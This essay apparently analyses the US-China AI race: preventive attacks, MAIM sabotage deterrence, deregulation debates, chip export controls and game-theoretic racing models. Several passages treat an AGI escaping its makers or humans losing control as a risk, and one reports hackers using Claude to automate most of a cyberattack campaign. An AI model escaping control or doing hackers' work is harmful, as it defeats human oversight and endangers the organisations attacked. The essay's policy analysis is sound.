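Gwern's question is just as hard to answer for people who fear a Chinese victory. If China got AGI first, it would also have to stop American companies, which have far more computing power, from catching up. It would have to disable American laboratories, and probably American nuclear weapons, before its lead ran out. Anyone who expects China to dominate the world should be able to explain roughly how it would do this.

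### When would a state strike first?

A country might also attack to stop a rival from getting AGI. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a working paper that RAND later published, concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a country is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The paper relies on political reasoning and three scenarios rather than data. Its conclusion still makes sense, because a country that already has AGI knows what it is worth and may have better weapons, while a country that is behind would have to attack a stronger opponent over something that does not yet exist.

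Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes an analysis in which the danger of an attack on a rival depends on four things: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. The danger is highest when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they think the change will be quick and lasting. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees an uncomfortable choice here, because explaining to politicians how powerful AI might become could make them more likely to start a war over it.

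Suppose an attack on a rival's data centres would halve the chance of the rival dominating the world but carry a 10% risk of nuclear war, which the attacker's leaders consider equally bad. If they put the chance of domination at 5%, the attack would be foolish, because it would reduce that chance by only 2.5 percentage points. If they put it at 50%, the reduction would be 25 points, which outweighs the added risk of war. The attack starts to look worthwhile above 20%. The result depends on the leaders' estimate, whether or not AGI would really give anyone a decisive advantage.

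RAND has seen something similar in exercises where participants discussed how the US government should respond to the arrival of an AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Participants don't face the consequences of their choices, so this is only weak evidence of what real officials would do.

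Foreign governments may also feel threatened by a company that Washington considers private. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The analysts consistently treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

Rendall and colleagues give some reasons to worry less about war. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to fight over it, and it is hard to imagine China or America attacking a nuclear power over computers that seem harmless. But America risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and it might do so again if Chinese AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Miles Brundage, who wrote another chapter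 of the volume in which Fearon's appears, worries that AI could change the balance of power within weeks or months, whereas the Cold War powers had years to work out how to live with each other's weapons. Data centres are already targets in war, at least in countries that can't retaliate with nuclear weapons. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

### Deterrence by sabotage

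In 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose company had advertised the "AI War" a few weeks earlier, proposed using this danger as a deterrent. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* describes "mutually assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with mutually assured destruction. If either country made a bid for AI dominance, the other would sabotage the project, first through covert action or open cyberattacks, and by bombing the data centres only as a last resort. If both countries expected this, neither would try.

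MAIM is appealing partly because it needs no trust, but it does require each government to fear the other's superintelligence enough to risk a war. The first premise listed in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, meaning that the Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. If Beijing thinks superintelligence is an American fantasy, it has no reason to threaten anyone over it.

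*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) is a RAND review of the proposal. A later essay by one of the three, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says the basic threat "just isn’t credible". Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Spies would seldom know enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war, and nobody has said how much progress would be too much. Unlike a nuclear explosion, which is hard to mistake for anything else, a training run for a superintelligence might look from outside like one for a better chatbot.

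Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more sympathetic to MAIM, because it might give researchers more time to work on safety. They doubt that it could stop AI permanently, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let a country train dangerous systems without huge data centres that an enemy could find. They also worry that cyberattacks might fail against a project with thousands of AIs fixing its software, which would leave bombing as the only option much sooner than Hendrycks and his co-authors hope.

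RAND researchers have suggested almost the opposite of MAIM. Burdette and Demelash want data centres to be dispersed and hardened so that nobody is tempted to attack them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want America to make its AI industry more resilient and learn to counter new weapons, whoever builds AGI first. MAIM and the RAND approach both aim to prevent war, but a government can't fully adopt both, because MAIM works only as long as data centres stay easy to destroy. Hardening them would also make it more difficult for anyone outside to stop a project that was going badly wrong.

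## How the claim is used to argue for speed and for chip controls

Most politicians who warn about a Chinese AGI want American companies to build AI faster or want China to have fewer advanced chips, and many want both. Few want to bomb data centres. Faster development and chip controls can conflict, because the controls regulate American industry and reduce Nvidia's sales. If the controls work, they also give America less reason to hurry.

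### What Washington means by winning

The clearest official call for a race to AGI came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department to give the industry its top priority rating, which moves an order ahead of a supplier's other work. It defined AGI as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which many researchers would call superintelligence.

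The commission did not explain in its recommendation what China would do with such a system, or show that Beijing had a similar programme. It seems to have assumed that building one first would bring a large and lasting advantage. Without that assumption, a crash programme makes much less sense, because America could let its companies build one at their own pace.

Eight months later the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*. Its goal is American "global dominance" in AI. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI industry would set technical standards and gain economic and military benefits. The administration wanted to remove regulations, speed up permits for data centres and power stations, and sell American chips and models to friendly countries. It also wanted stricter enforcement of chip controls. The case for these policies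 doesn't depend on AGI, or on a prediction that China would try to rule the world.

Vice President JD Vance had made a similar case in a speech in Paris that February. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes his warning that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He also said that authoritarian governments had used AI to strengthen their armies, watch people and spread propaganda. These complaints are serious, but they concern what governments already do with ordinary AI.

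Trump rejected a slowdown at the end of September 2026, two weeks after Amodei had asked the industry to pace itself. CBS News and other outlets reported him saying that America was "not going to be putting on brakes". He was defending a lead that he puts at a year or more. It is hard to tell whether he meant AGI, because he now calls all AI "super intelligence". Bessent had made the argument in apocalyptic terms earlier that month.

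The strongest form of the world-control claim appears mostly in interviews and essays, while the main policy documents rely on more ordinary ambitions. Those ambitions can justify measures such as cheaper electricity or quicker building permits, but not a serious risk of losing control of AI. A government might accept some risk of that kind to prevent permanent Chinese rule, but it would be irrational to accept it for a larger share of the cloud-computing market.

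### Does "China must not win" mean "regulate less"?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by Peking University law professor Gilad Abiri, calls this inference the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every month gained by moving faster is worth more to national security than any safety government oversight could provide. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which never became law. Its supporters warned that America would lose to China without it.

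Abiri thinks the inference holds only if a lead gained by deregulating lasts, the rules slow developers down substantially, and the extra speed makes the country safer overall.

He argues against the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months. Test scores are a poor measure of a lead, but estimates in months also suggest that it is short. A supporter of deregulation could reply that a short lead makes delay more serious, since a rule that causes a two-month delay would use up more than a quarter of a seven-month lead. Whether that matters depends on what anyone could do with seven months, which is probably too little time to gain a decisive advantage at the present pace of progress.

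Abiri's evidence on the second assumption is weaker. He says that well-designed rules often help innovation, and that environmental standards created the carmakers Tesla and BYD. But a clean-air rule makes people buy electric cars, while a rule about testing chatbots would increase their sales only if it made customers trust them more. He needed only to say that rules differ in their effects on innovation. Electricity supply is the most obvious constraint on American AI. In his Senate testimony, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) said that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added. Someone who worries mainly about China should therefore care much more about permits for power stations than about a few weeks of safety tests.

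The third assumption looks the most doubtful. Abiri expects deregulation to help America's enemies, first with hacking and disinformation and later with biological weapons, before anyone builds an AGI that nobody can control. Chhabra gave an example of such hacking. In September 2025 Anthropic caught hackers, who it believes were sponsored by the Chinese state, using its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. The AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The hackers could do this with an American model, without a Chinese AGI.

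Some rules would even protect the lead. Suppose security requirements delay American companies by half a month a year but cut the yearly chance that China steals a leading model from 30% to 15%. If a theft would wipe out a seven-month lead, the rules save

0.15 × 7 ≈ 1 month

a year on average, which is twice what they cost. The figures are invented, but anyone who says that a rule would help China win ought to do some version of this sum.

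Light regulation has a better defence than the one Abiri attacks. Nobody knows yet which tests predict that a model will be dangerous, and a law is hard to change once companies have organised themselves around it. California's 2024 safety bill, which the governor vetoed that September, would have applied mainly to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The same month, OpenAI released a model that did much better on hard problems by spending more computing time on each answer, which a training threshold doesn't measure. Detailed rules also cost a small company proportionately more than a large one.

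American rules also don't bind Chinese developers. Anyone can download many Chinese models for free, and CAISI found DeepSeek's models far easier to misuse than American ones. If Washington made American models more expensive or delayed their release, some customers would switch to models with weaker safeguards, which might make the world less safe.

This is a good argument against elaborate rules that Congress would have to base on guesses. It is less persuasive against requiring companies to secure their models, report serious incidents and publish their test results, because those rules cost little and don't require anyone to predict how the technology will develop. The argument also barely depends on China. Companies that invoke China to oppose a particular rule need to show that the rule would reduce the lead more than it protects it, but they usually don't.

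### How fewer chips are meant to slow China down

Developers train a large model by running many thousands of chips together, often for months. The computing power they use for the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's December 2025 report for the Council on Foreign Relations. A laboratory that has to keep using the same chips soon falls behind. It also has fewer chips for serving customers and for experiments that might lead to better methods.

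Washington tries to restrict China's supply of AI chips at several points. It limits sales of the best finished chips. It stops TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, from making advanced AI chips for Chinese designers. With its allies, it also keeps the best chipmaking machines out of China, especially the extreme ultraviolet machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. McGuire says this has left SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, with a manufacturing process that Nvidia last used for a chip it released in 2020.

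Chhabra called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Washington can do little about how many engineers China trains or how many power stations it builds, but it can restrict this access because only a few companies in friendly countries make the machines that China lacks.

A rough calculation shows how a shortage of chips becomes a delay. If both countries' compute grows 4.2 times a year and the leader has R times as much, the follower reaches any given amount later by

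log R ÷ log 4.2 years

Anthropic cites an estimate that with tighter controls America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. By the formula, China would then be 1.7 years behind, within the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hopes for. The same formula gives the present gap of six to nine months if America has only two or three times as much compute. The calculation assumes that both countries use equally good methods and put the same share of their chips into their largest models.

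America's advantage in making chips is far larger than that, so Chinese laboratories must be making up the difference. Distillation and clever engineering account for some of it. The laboratories also use chips that China neither made nor legally imported. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, a practice that American law did not clearly forbid at the time.

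### Where the Huawei figures come from

In its paper on 2028, Anthropic says that Huawei will produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It attributes these figures to an analysis of the two companies' plans but doesn't name the analyst in the text. The figures match those in McGuire's report, which is probably the source.

McGuire, who used to work for the US government, multiplied the number of chips he expected each company to make by the power of each chip. He gave Huawei very generous assumptions, with two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. He expected Nvidia to make about ten million in 2027. Huawei would then make about 40% as many chips as Nvidia, but each would be only about a twentieth as powerful on average:

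0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02

or 2%. The share falls even though Huawei doubles its output, because Nvidia makes more chips too and improves them much faster. On assumptions closer to published estimates, McGuire gets less than 3% for 2026 and 1% for 2027. (He is slightly inconsistent about the generous case for 2026, which he puts at 4% in one place and about 5% in another.)

These percentages cover only two companies, so they don't compare China with America as a whole. They leave out Huawei's domestic rivals, such as Cambricon. Chinese makers together delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. The percentages also leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which Anthropic mentions as a further American advantage. They count only new production, so they exclude the Nvidia chips that Chinese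 companies already own, smuggle in or rent.

The forecast that the gap will widen also depends on product plans, which companies often miss. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* looked at chips that companies had already released and found that the gap had narrowed. The best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018, but only three times as fast when Epoch compared them. McGuire put the gap at five times in late 2025 and expects it to reach seventeen times by the second half of 2027. Both could be right if China narrowed the gap while it could still use foreign factories but has stalled since losing access to them.

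Chhabra said that American-designed chips are produced in greater quantities than Chinese ones, "likely by two orders of magnitude", or about a hundred times. This seems too high for the number of chips. By the estimates McGuire collected, Nvidia made about 4.5 million in 2025, and the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000, a ratio of about 22. Chhabra's figure would be about right for total computing power, because he estimates that each American chip is four times as capable, which raises the ratio to roughly 90.

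On any of these estimates, China makes far less computing power than America does. This shortage is a severe handicap in a race to train the world's best model. It matters much less to police who want to recognise faces, since 2% of a very large number is still a lot of chips.

### From the A100 to the H200

When the Commerce Department introduced the controls in October 2022, its stated reasons were military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. It did not cite AGI, although some of the people behind the policy took AGI seriously. McGuire describes the goal more broadly, as giving America the largest possible advantage in AI. The rules have changed repeatedly since 2022.

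| Date | What Washington did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Banned sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, and of many chipmaking tools |
| October 2023 | Extended the ban to slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China, and to Chinese companies' purchases in other countries |
| December 2024 | Restricted the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need |
| January 2025 | Published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to much of the world |
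| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made to comply with the rules |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July and August 2025 | Agreed to allow H20 sales again, in return for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| January 2026 | Began to consider H200 applications case by case |
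| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries |

Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China was the largest retreat from chip controls. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. Six days before the decision, Chhabra had urged senators not to allow such sales. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

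Under the January rule, Nvidia could ship China and Macau at most half as many of the chips as it sold to American customers for domestic use. Laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25% tariff on them as they passed through the country. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) also lists a rule that exports must not reduce supplies to American buyers. That condition addresses a conflict between exporting chips and racing, because selling chips to Alibaba leaves fewer for American laboratories while factories can't keep up with demand.

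By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD wanted to sell. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) cites these figures from records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's best chip has about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, which is similar to the H200. The approved chips would therefore have matched about 1.5 million of Huawei's, more than McGuire's middle estimate of one million for Huawei's production in all of 2026.

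Over 30% of the approved chips were for companies now on a Pentagon list of firms with links to the Chinese military. Only Tencent was on the list when it was approved, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. The Pentagon had briefly added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February but did not formally relist them until June. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

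Far fewer chips arrived. Nvidia had delivered none by May, and in July Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very small, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of the H200 and related chips for the quarter that ended in October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them but didn't explain why.

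Beijing was also limiting imports. Financial Express cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's figures, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, and an H200 normally costs tens of thousands of dollars. Either the number is wrong, or most of the chips came from other sellers or from sales that Nvidia had not yet counted.

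### Closing the rental loophole

A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. The 2023 rule covered chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it was unclear whether that included chips in Malaysia that a Chinese company used over the internet.

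The new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre worldwide that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Leading laboratories train their models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so the limit covers any serious attempt to compete with them. The rule exempts systems that recommend products and videos on commercial websites. It also requires licences for most advanced chips going to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, and formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

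The rule may be hard to enforce. A data centre has to find out who ultimately owns its customers, and a Chinese company could try to rent through an intermediary. The rule covers that too, but it can be enforced only if somebody notices. It may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside the export rules. The department had also asked Congress for a new law to cover it, but now maintains that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023.

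The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), justifies the rule on national security grounds. The announcement does not mention AGI or forecast what China would do with more computing power.

The rule appeared a few days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid allegations about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose chips Chinese firms use remotely. Politics probably influenced the timing. According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that government departments disagreed about it.

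### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

Huang spent months lobbying for permission to sell in China. He argued that keeping American chipmakers out would help their Chinese competitors. Every Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia becomes a Huawei customer, and Huawei can spend the money on better chips. Developers also write their programs for Nvidia's software, CUDA, and the time and effort needed to move to another company's chips make it hard for Huawei to win them over. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

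The sales figures partly support Huang. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026). Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. Bernstein Research projects that Chinese makers will supply 55% of the country's AI chips by 2027, up from 17% in 2023, and will be able to make more than the country needs by 2028, according to Forkast.

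The second half of that projection is hard to reconcile with McGuire's figures, since he expects China's shortage to get worse. Perhaps Bernstein and McGuire mean different things by demand. A Chinese company that can't get enough good chips may plan smaller models and buy fewer chips, so Huawei could meet all the demand while China fell further behind. Huawei's market share would therefore reveal very little about how good its chips are. An Nvidia spokesperson made the opposite claim to The Wire China (2026), that China's ability to build competitive AI on its own chips is "a fact". Nvidia has an obvious interest in that being true, because it would make the controls pointless.

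Anthropic replies that China was trying to make its own chips long before the 2022 controls. Beijing had launched its national chip fund and its Made in China 2025 strategy years earlier. Chhabra thinks the Party will tolerate other countries depending on Chinese technology but not China depending on theirs, and that it will buy American chips only until it can do without them. Beijing's treatment of the H200 fits this view. It left hundreds of thousands of the chips waiting in Hong Kong, which it would not have done if cheap access to good chips could make it dependent. McGuire explains Beijing's earlier refusal to import the H20 differently, saying it was holding out for something better.

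The controls could still have sped up a shift that was already happening. They gave Huawei customers it would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia, and they convinced Chinese companies that Washington could cut them off at any time. But they also denied Huawei the machines it needs to make better chips. Nvidia's argument therefore best supports selling China finished chips but not the tools to make them, which would take customers away from Huawei and still hold back its chip production.

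Chinese dependence on American chips also gives Washington less leverage than it seems to. Washington can use that leverage only by threatening to stop sales, and each threat gives Beijing another reason to buy from Huawei. In 2025, Washington restricted sales of the H20 and then allowed them again within about four months. No sensible Chinese company would rely on such an uncertain supply for the long term, however good the chips were.

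Much of the disagreement is about when AGI will arrive. Suppose that selling H200s to China would give it 50% more computing power for the next three years but delay Huawei's progress by two years. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 should oppose the sales, because China would have the extra computing power just when it matters most. But someone who expects AGI in 2045 might accept them, because by then it will matter far more whether China has its own chip industry. Anthropic expects "transformative" AI by 2028, which partly explains why it opposes such sales so strongly.

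### Do these policies need the world-control claim?

The argument for an American crash programme to build AGI depends on something like the claim that a Chinese AGI would seek world control. The programme would be enormously expensive and the hurry would make an accident more likely, so its supporters have to believe that coming second would be a disaster. They could believe this because a Chinese AGI could win a war over Taiwan or disable American infrastructure, even if they doubted that China would rule the world. But those dangers are smaller, and America could reduce them in other ways, such as by building more missiles or fixing its software.

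Most of the Action Plan doesn't depend on the claim. Faster permits and more power stations would be good or bad policy for ordinary economic reasons, regardless of Xi Jinping's intentions.

Concern for human rights in China is almost no reason for the United States to develop AI faster. A better American model would not help Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and the Chinese police can already do a great deal with the AI they have.

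The case for chip controls is stronger without the claim. Anthropic says that the Chinese army has bought DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to help with hacking. A country has good reason not to supply a possible enemy with the equipment for this, even if that enemy only wants Taiwan. Banning sales to the army alone would not be enough, because Chinese law can oblige private companies to help the state. The military argument would justify most of the present controls, though it must be weighed against the money that American companies lose. At the moment they lose fairly little. China supplied only about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its last quarter of H200 sales, compared with 20 to 25% of its total revenue before the controls.

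The human rights argument is good, but it supports different rules from the current chip controls. Facial recognition and phone monitoring can run on small numbers of chips much weaker than the ones Washington restricts. A government that mainly wanted to prevent repression would focus on restricting cameras, surveillance software and sales to the security agencies. Replacing human enforcers with powerful models, as Anthropic fears, would take a great deal of computing power, so limits on advanced chips might slow it down. They would be unlikely to stop it, because a state short of chips could give its police priority over consumers.

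People who really believe the world-control claim should want much stricter controls than America has, with no H200 sales to China and no plans to sell it anything better. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump suggested in November 2026 that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Bessent, who had said in September that nothing would matter if China won, told an interviewer on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older chips needed no further limits. He may think chips two generations old can't help China win, but by McGuire's figures, the ones his government had already approved were worth more than a year of Huawei's production.

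## How the claim affects the chances of a US-China agreement

When Bessent said America couldn't pause because China wouldn't, he was predicting what China would do and deciding how America should respond. Whether that response is wise depends on how likely China is to race and how bad it would be for America to hold back alone. A simple game shows how much each matters.

### When does holding back make sense?

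Two countries each decide whether to race to AGI or hold back. One country's payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −L |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

L measures how bad it is to hold back while the rival races. If the rival races with probability p, holding back is worth 3(1 − p) − Lp on average, and racing is worth 2(1 − p) + p. Holding back is better when

p < 1 ÷ (2 + L)

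Someone who thinks coming second would be only a disappointment might set L at 0, and would hold back as long as the chance of the rival racing was below 50%. Someone who believes the world-control claim would set L much higher. At L = 8, holding back makes sense only if that chance is below 10%. A believer will usually also think China is more likely to race, which adds a second reason to race. But in this game, even a believer would prefer that both countries hold back, and would hold back if they trusted the other side enough.

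Trust is no longer enough if racing alone is better than mutual restraint. If racing alone is worth 4 instead of 2, racing is better than holding back by 1 + Lp, which is positive for every p as long as L is zero or more. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race whatever they expect of each other, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get from mutual restraint.

The danger of losing control can reverse this. Suppose that whenever anyone races, both countries pay a cost c, which stands for the chance that a hastily built AGI escapes its makers. Holding back is then better when

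p < (c − 1) ÷ (c + L)

At L = 8, that means a chance below 18% if c = 3 and below 50% if c = 10. If c is less than 1, the countries are back in the prisoner's dilemma. If the rival is certain to race, racing is the better choice however large c is, because one racer is enough to create the full risk of disaster. That would change only if a second racer made a disaster much more likely.

### What formal models of racing add

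Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyse a similar game for RAND. Their two countries choose only whether to develop AGI carefully or quickly, and one of them always gets it first. The winner receives A and the loser receives B. If only one country hurries, the careful one still wins with probability x, which is less than half. Both pay c if either hurries. The result is a prisoner's dilemma when

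(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If c is larger than that, careful development by both countries is stable, though so is a race.

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the left side is 24. The countries can then cooperate if they rate the shared danger above 24. Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive because the loser can still use the winner's technology, but someone who believes the world-control claim would disagree. If B is −100, the left side rises to 60, and the countries have to rate the danger two and a half times as high before they can cooperate.

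The model also assumes that both governments see the same stakes, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. This limitation is important here because one government's belief in the claim can start a race that the other didn't want. Suppose the shared danger is 40. Washington believes the claim and feels a temptation of 60 to hurry, while Beijing feels one of only 24. Beijing would be careful if Washington were, but Washington will hurry in any case, so Beijing's best reply is to hurry too.

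In a second version, the countries choose repeatedly until one of them builds AGI. Cooperation is easier while AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because each country can punish cheating later and the ordinary profits from AI matter more. Governments should therefore seek an agreement early, though that is when they are least likely to see the need for one. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND analysis, finds that adding dangers that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

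Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, ask how much safety competing teams would sacrifice. Each team has a skill level between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and the lower its safety, the likelier its AI is to cause a disaster. The model also includes enmity, e, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The world-control claim at full strength sets e at 1. If there are n teams and none of them knows how skilled anyone is, the chance of disaster is

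1 − µ ÷ (e × n)

or zero if µ is larger than e × n. With two teams and µ = 1, full enmity gives a 50% chance of disaster, while an enmity of 0.5 gives none. Five teams with full enmity face an 80% chance.

More information usually raises the risk of disaster in the model. In the two-team example with full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% if the teams learn their own skill levels, or each other's. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety. But the teams in the model can't make agreements or decide not to race, so the result doesn't show that letting rivals inspect each other under an agreement would be dangerous. An inspector's confirmation that a rival has kept its promise is more reassuring than information about the rival's skill.

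The percentages mean little by themselves, because nobody can measure enmity on a scale from 0 to 1 and real engineers can't trade a unit of safety for a unit of speed. The more useful result is that fear of a rival's success leads teams to accept more danger, even if the fear is justified.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay by a philosophy teacher, considers an agreement not to build superintelligence at all. If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, then once the chance of losing control exceeds 10%, each country will keep the agreement as long as it trusts the other to do so. Katzke and Futerman call this kind of situation a trust dilemma. The 10% threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be, because there is no race if both countries keep the agreement. But in RAND's game, one country always loses, even if both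 are careful. So someone who believes the world-control claim has a reason to prefer a complete halt to a promise to go carefully, though they would need more confidence that China was keeping its word.

### How American talk sounds in Beijing

Beijing has to make the same calculation, and American officials have given it good reason to expect a race. The Trump administration's official plan is called *Winning the Race* and aims for global dominance. After the September summit, Trump said of the Chinese, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," according to CBS News.

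Chinese officials answer such talk with both complaints and offers to cooperate. The foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September essay as "fearmongering", but after the summit it said that all parties could "strengthen exchanges, discuss in-depth and seek consensus", according to The Straits Times. In November the commerce ministry threatened to retaliate against the new American chip rules. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, as saying "China needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls."

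Abraham and colleagues note that a security dilemma is worse when weapons for attack and defence look alike. AI is an extreme case, since a model that finds weaknesses in software can help engineers fix them or help hackers exploit them. Washington may restrict China's access to chips to protect itself from Chinese hacking, but a Chinese general could just as easily see the restrictions as preparation for an American attack.

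In this way, the claim could cause the race it describes. Suppose that L is 8 in the first game above, and each government thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is racing, so both hold back. A speech in Washington about dominating the world with AI then raises Beijing's estimate to 15%, and Beijing starts a crash programme. American intelligence discovers the programme, and the speaker takes it as confirmation of the claim. Neither government ever wanted a race. Rendall and colleagues have a similar worry, that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold.

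Smaller real-world examples include Beijing's push to match Claude Mythos Preview and the false belief about America that helped sustain the Soviet biological weapons programme.

But talk may matter less than this suggests. Beijing can see American companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and that would worry it whatever American politicians said. It can also see Washington repeatedly loosening chip controls, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that America isn't consistently racing. Although a congressional commission called for an American Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, there is still no public sign of a Chinese one.

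### Does a lead bring Beijing to the table?

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic think an American lead makes a deal more likely, because China has little reason to accept limits while it might still win. Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty between close competitors would last. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his comparison with climate treaties, which he thinks should have been dramatically easier than an AI treaty. The view that a lead helps implies that Washington should convince Beijing it can't win, and tough talk might help do that.

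Pressure sometimes leads rivals to negotiate. Garcia Herrero thinks Beijing must now negotiate "night and day" with friendlier members of Trump's team to prevent further chip controls. In 1983 NATO began deploying new American missiles in Europe, and the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks. It returned in 1985, and in 1987 the two superpowers agreed to ban that class of missiles.

The early nuclear age is a less encouraging precedent, because America's overwhelming lead in 1946 did not produce a deal. That year, when only America had the bomb, it proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused to accept inspections while America kept its bombs, and built bombs of its own. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up.

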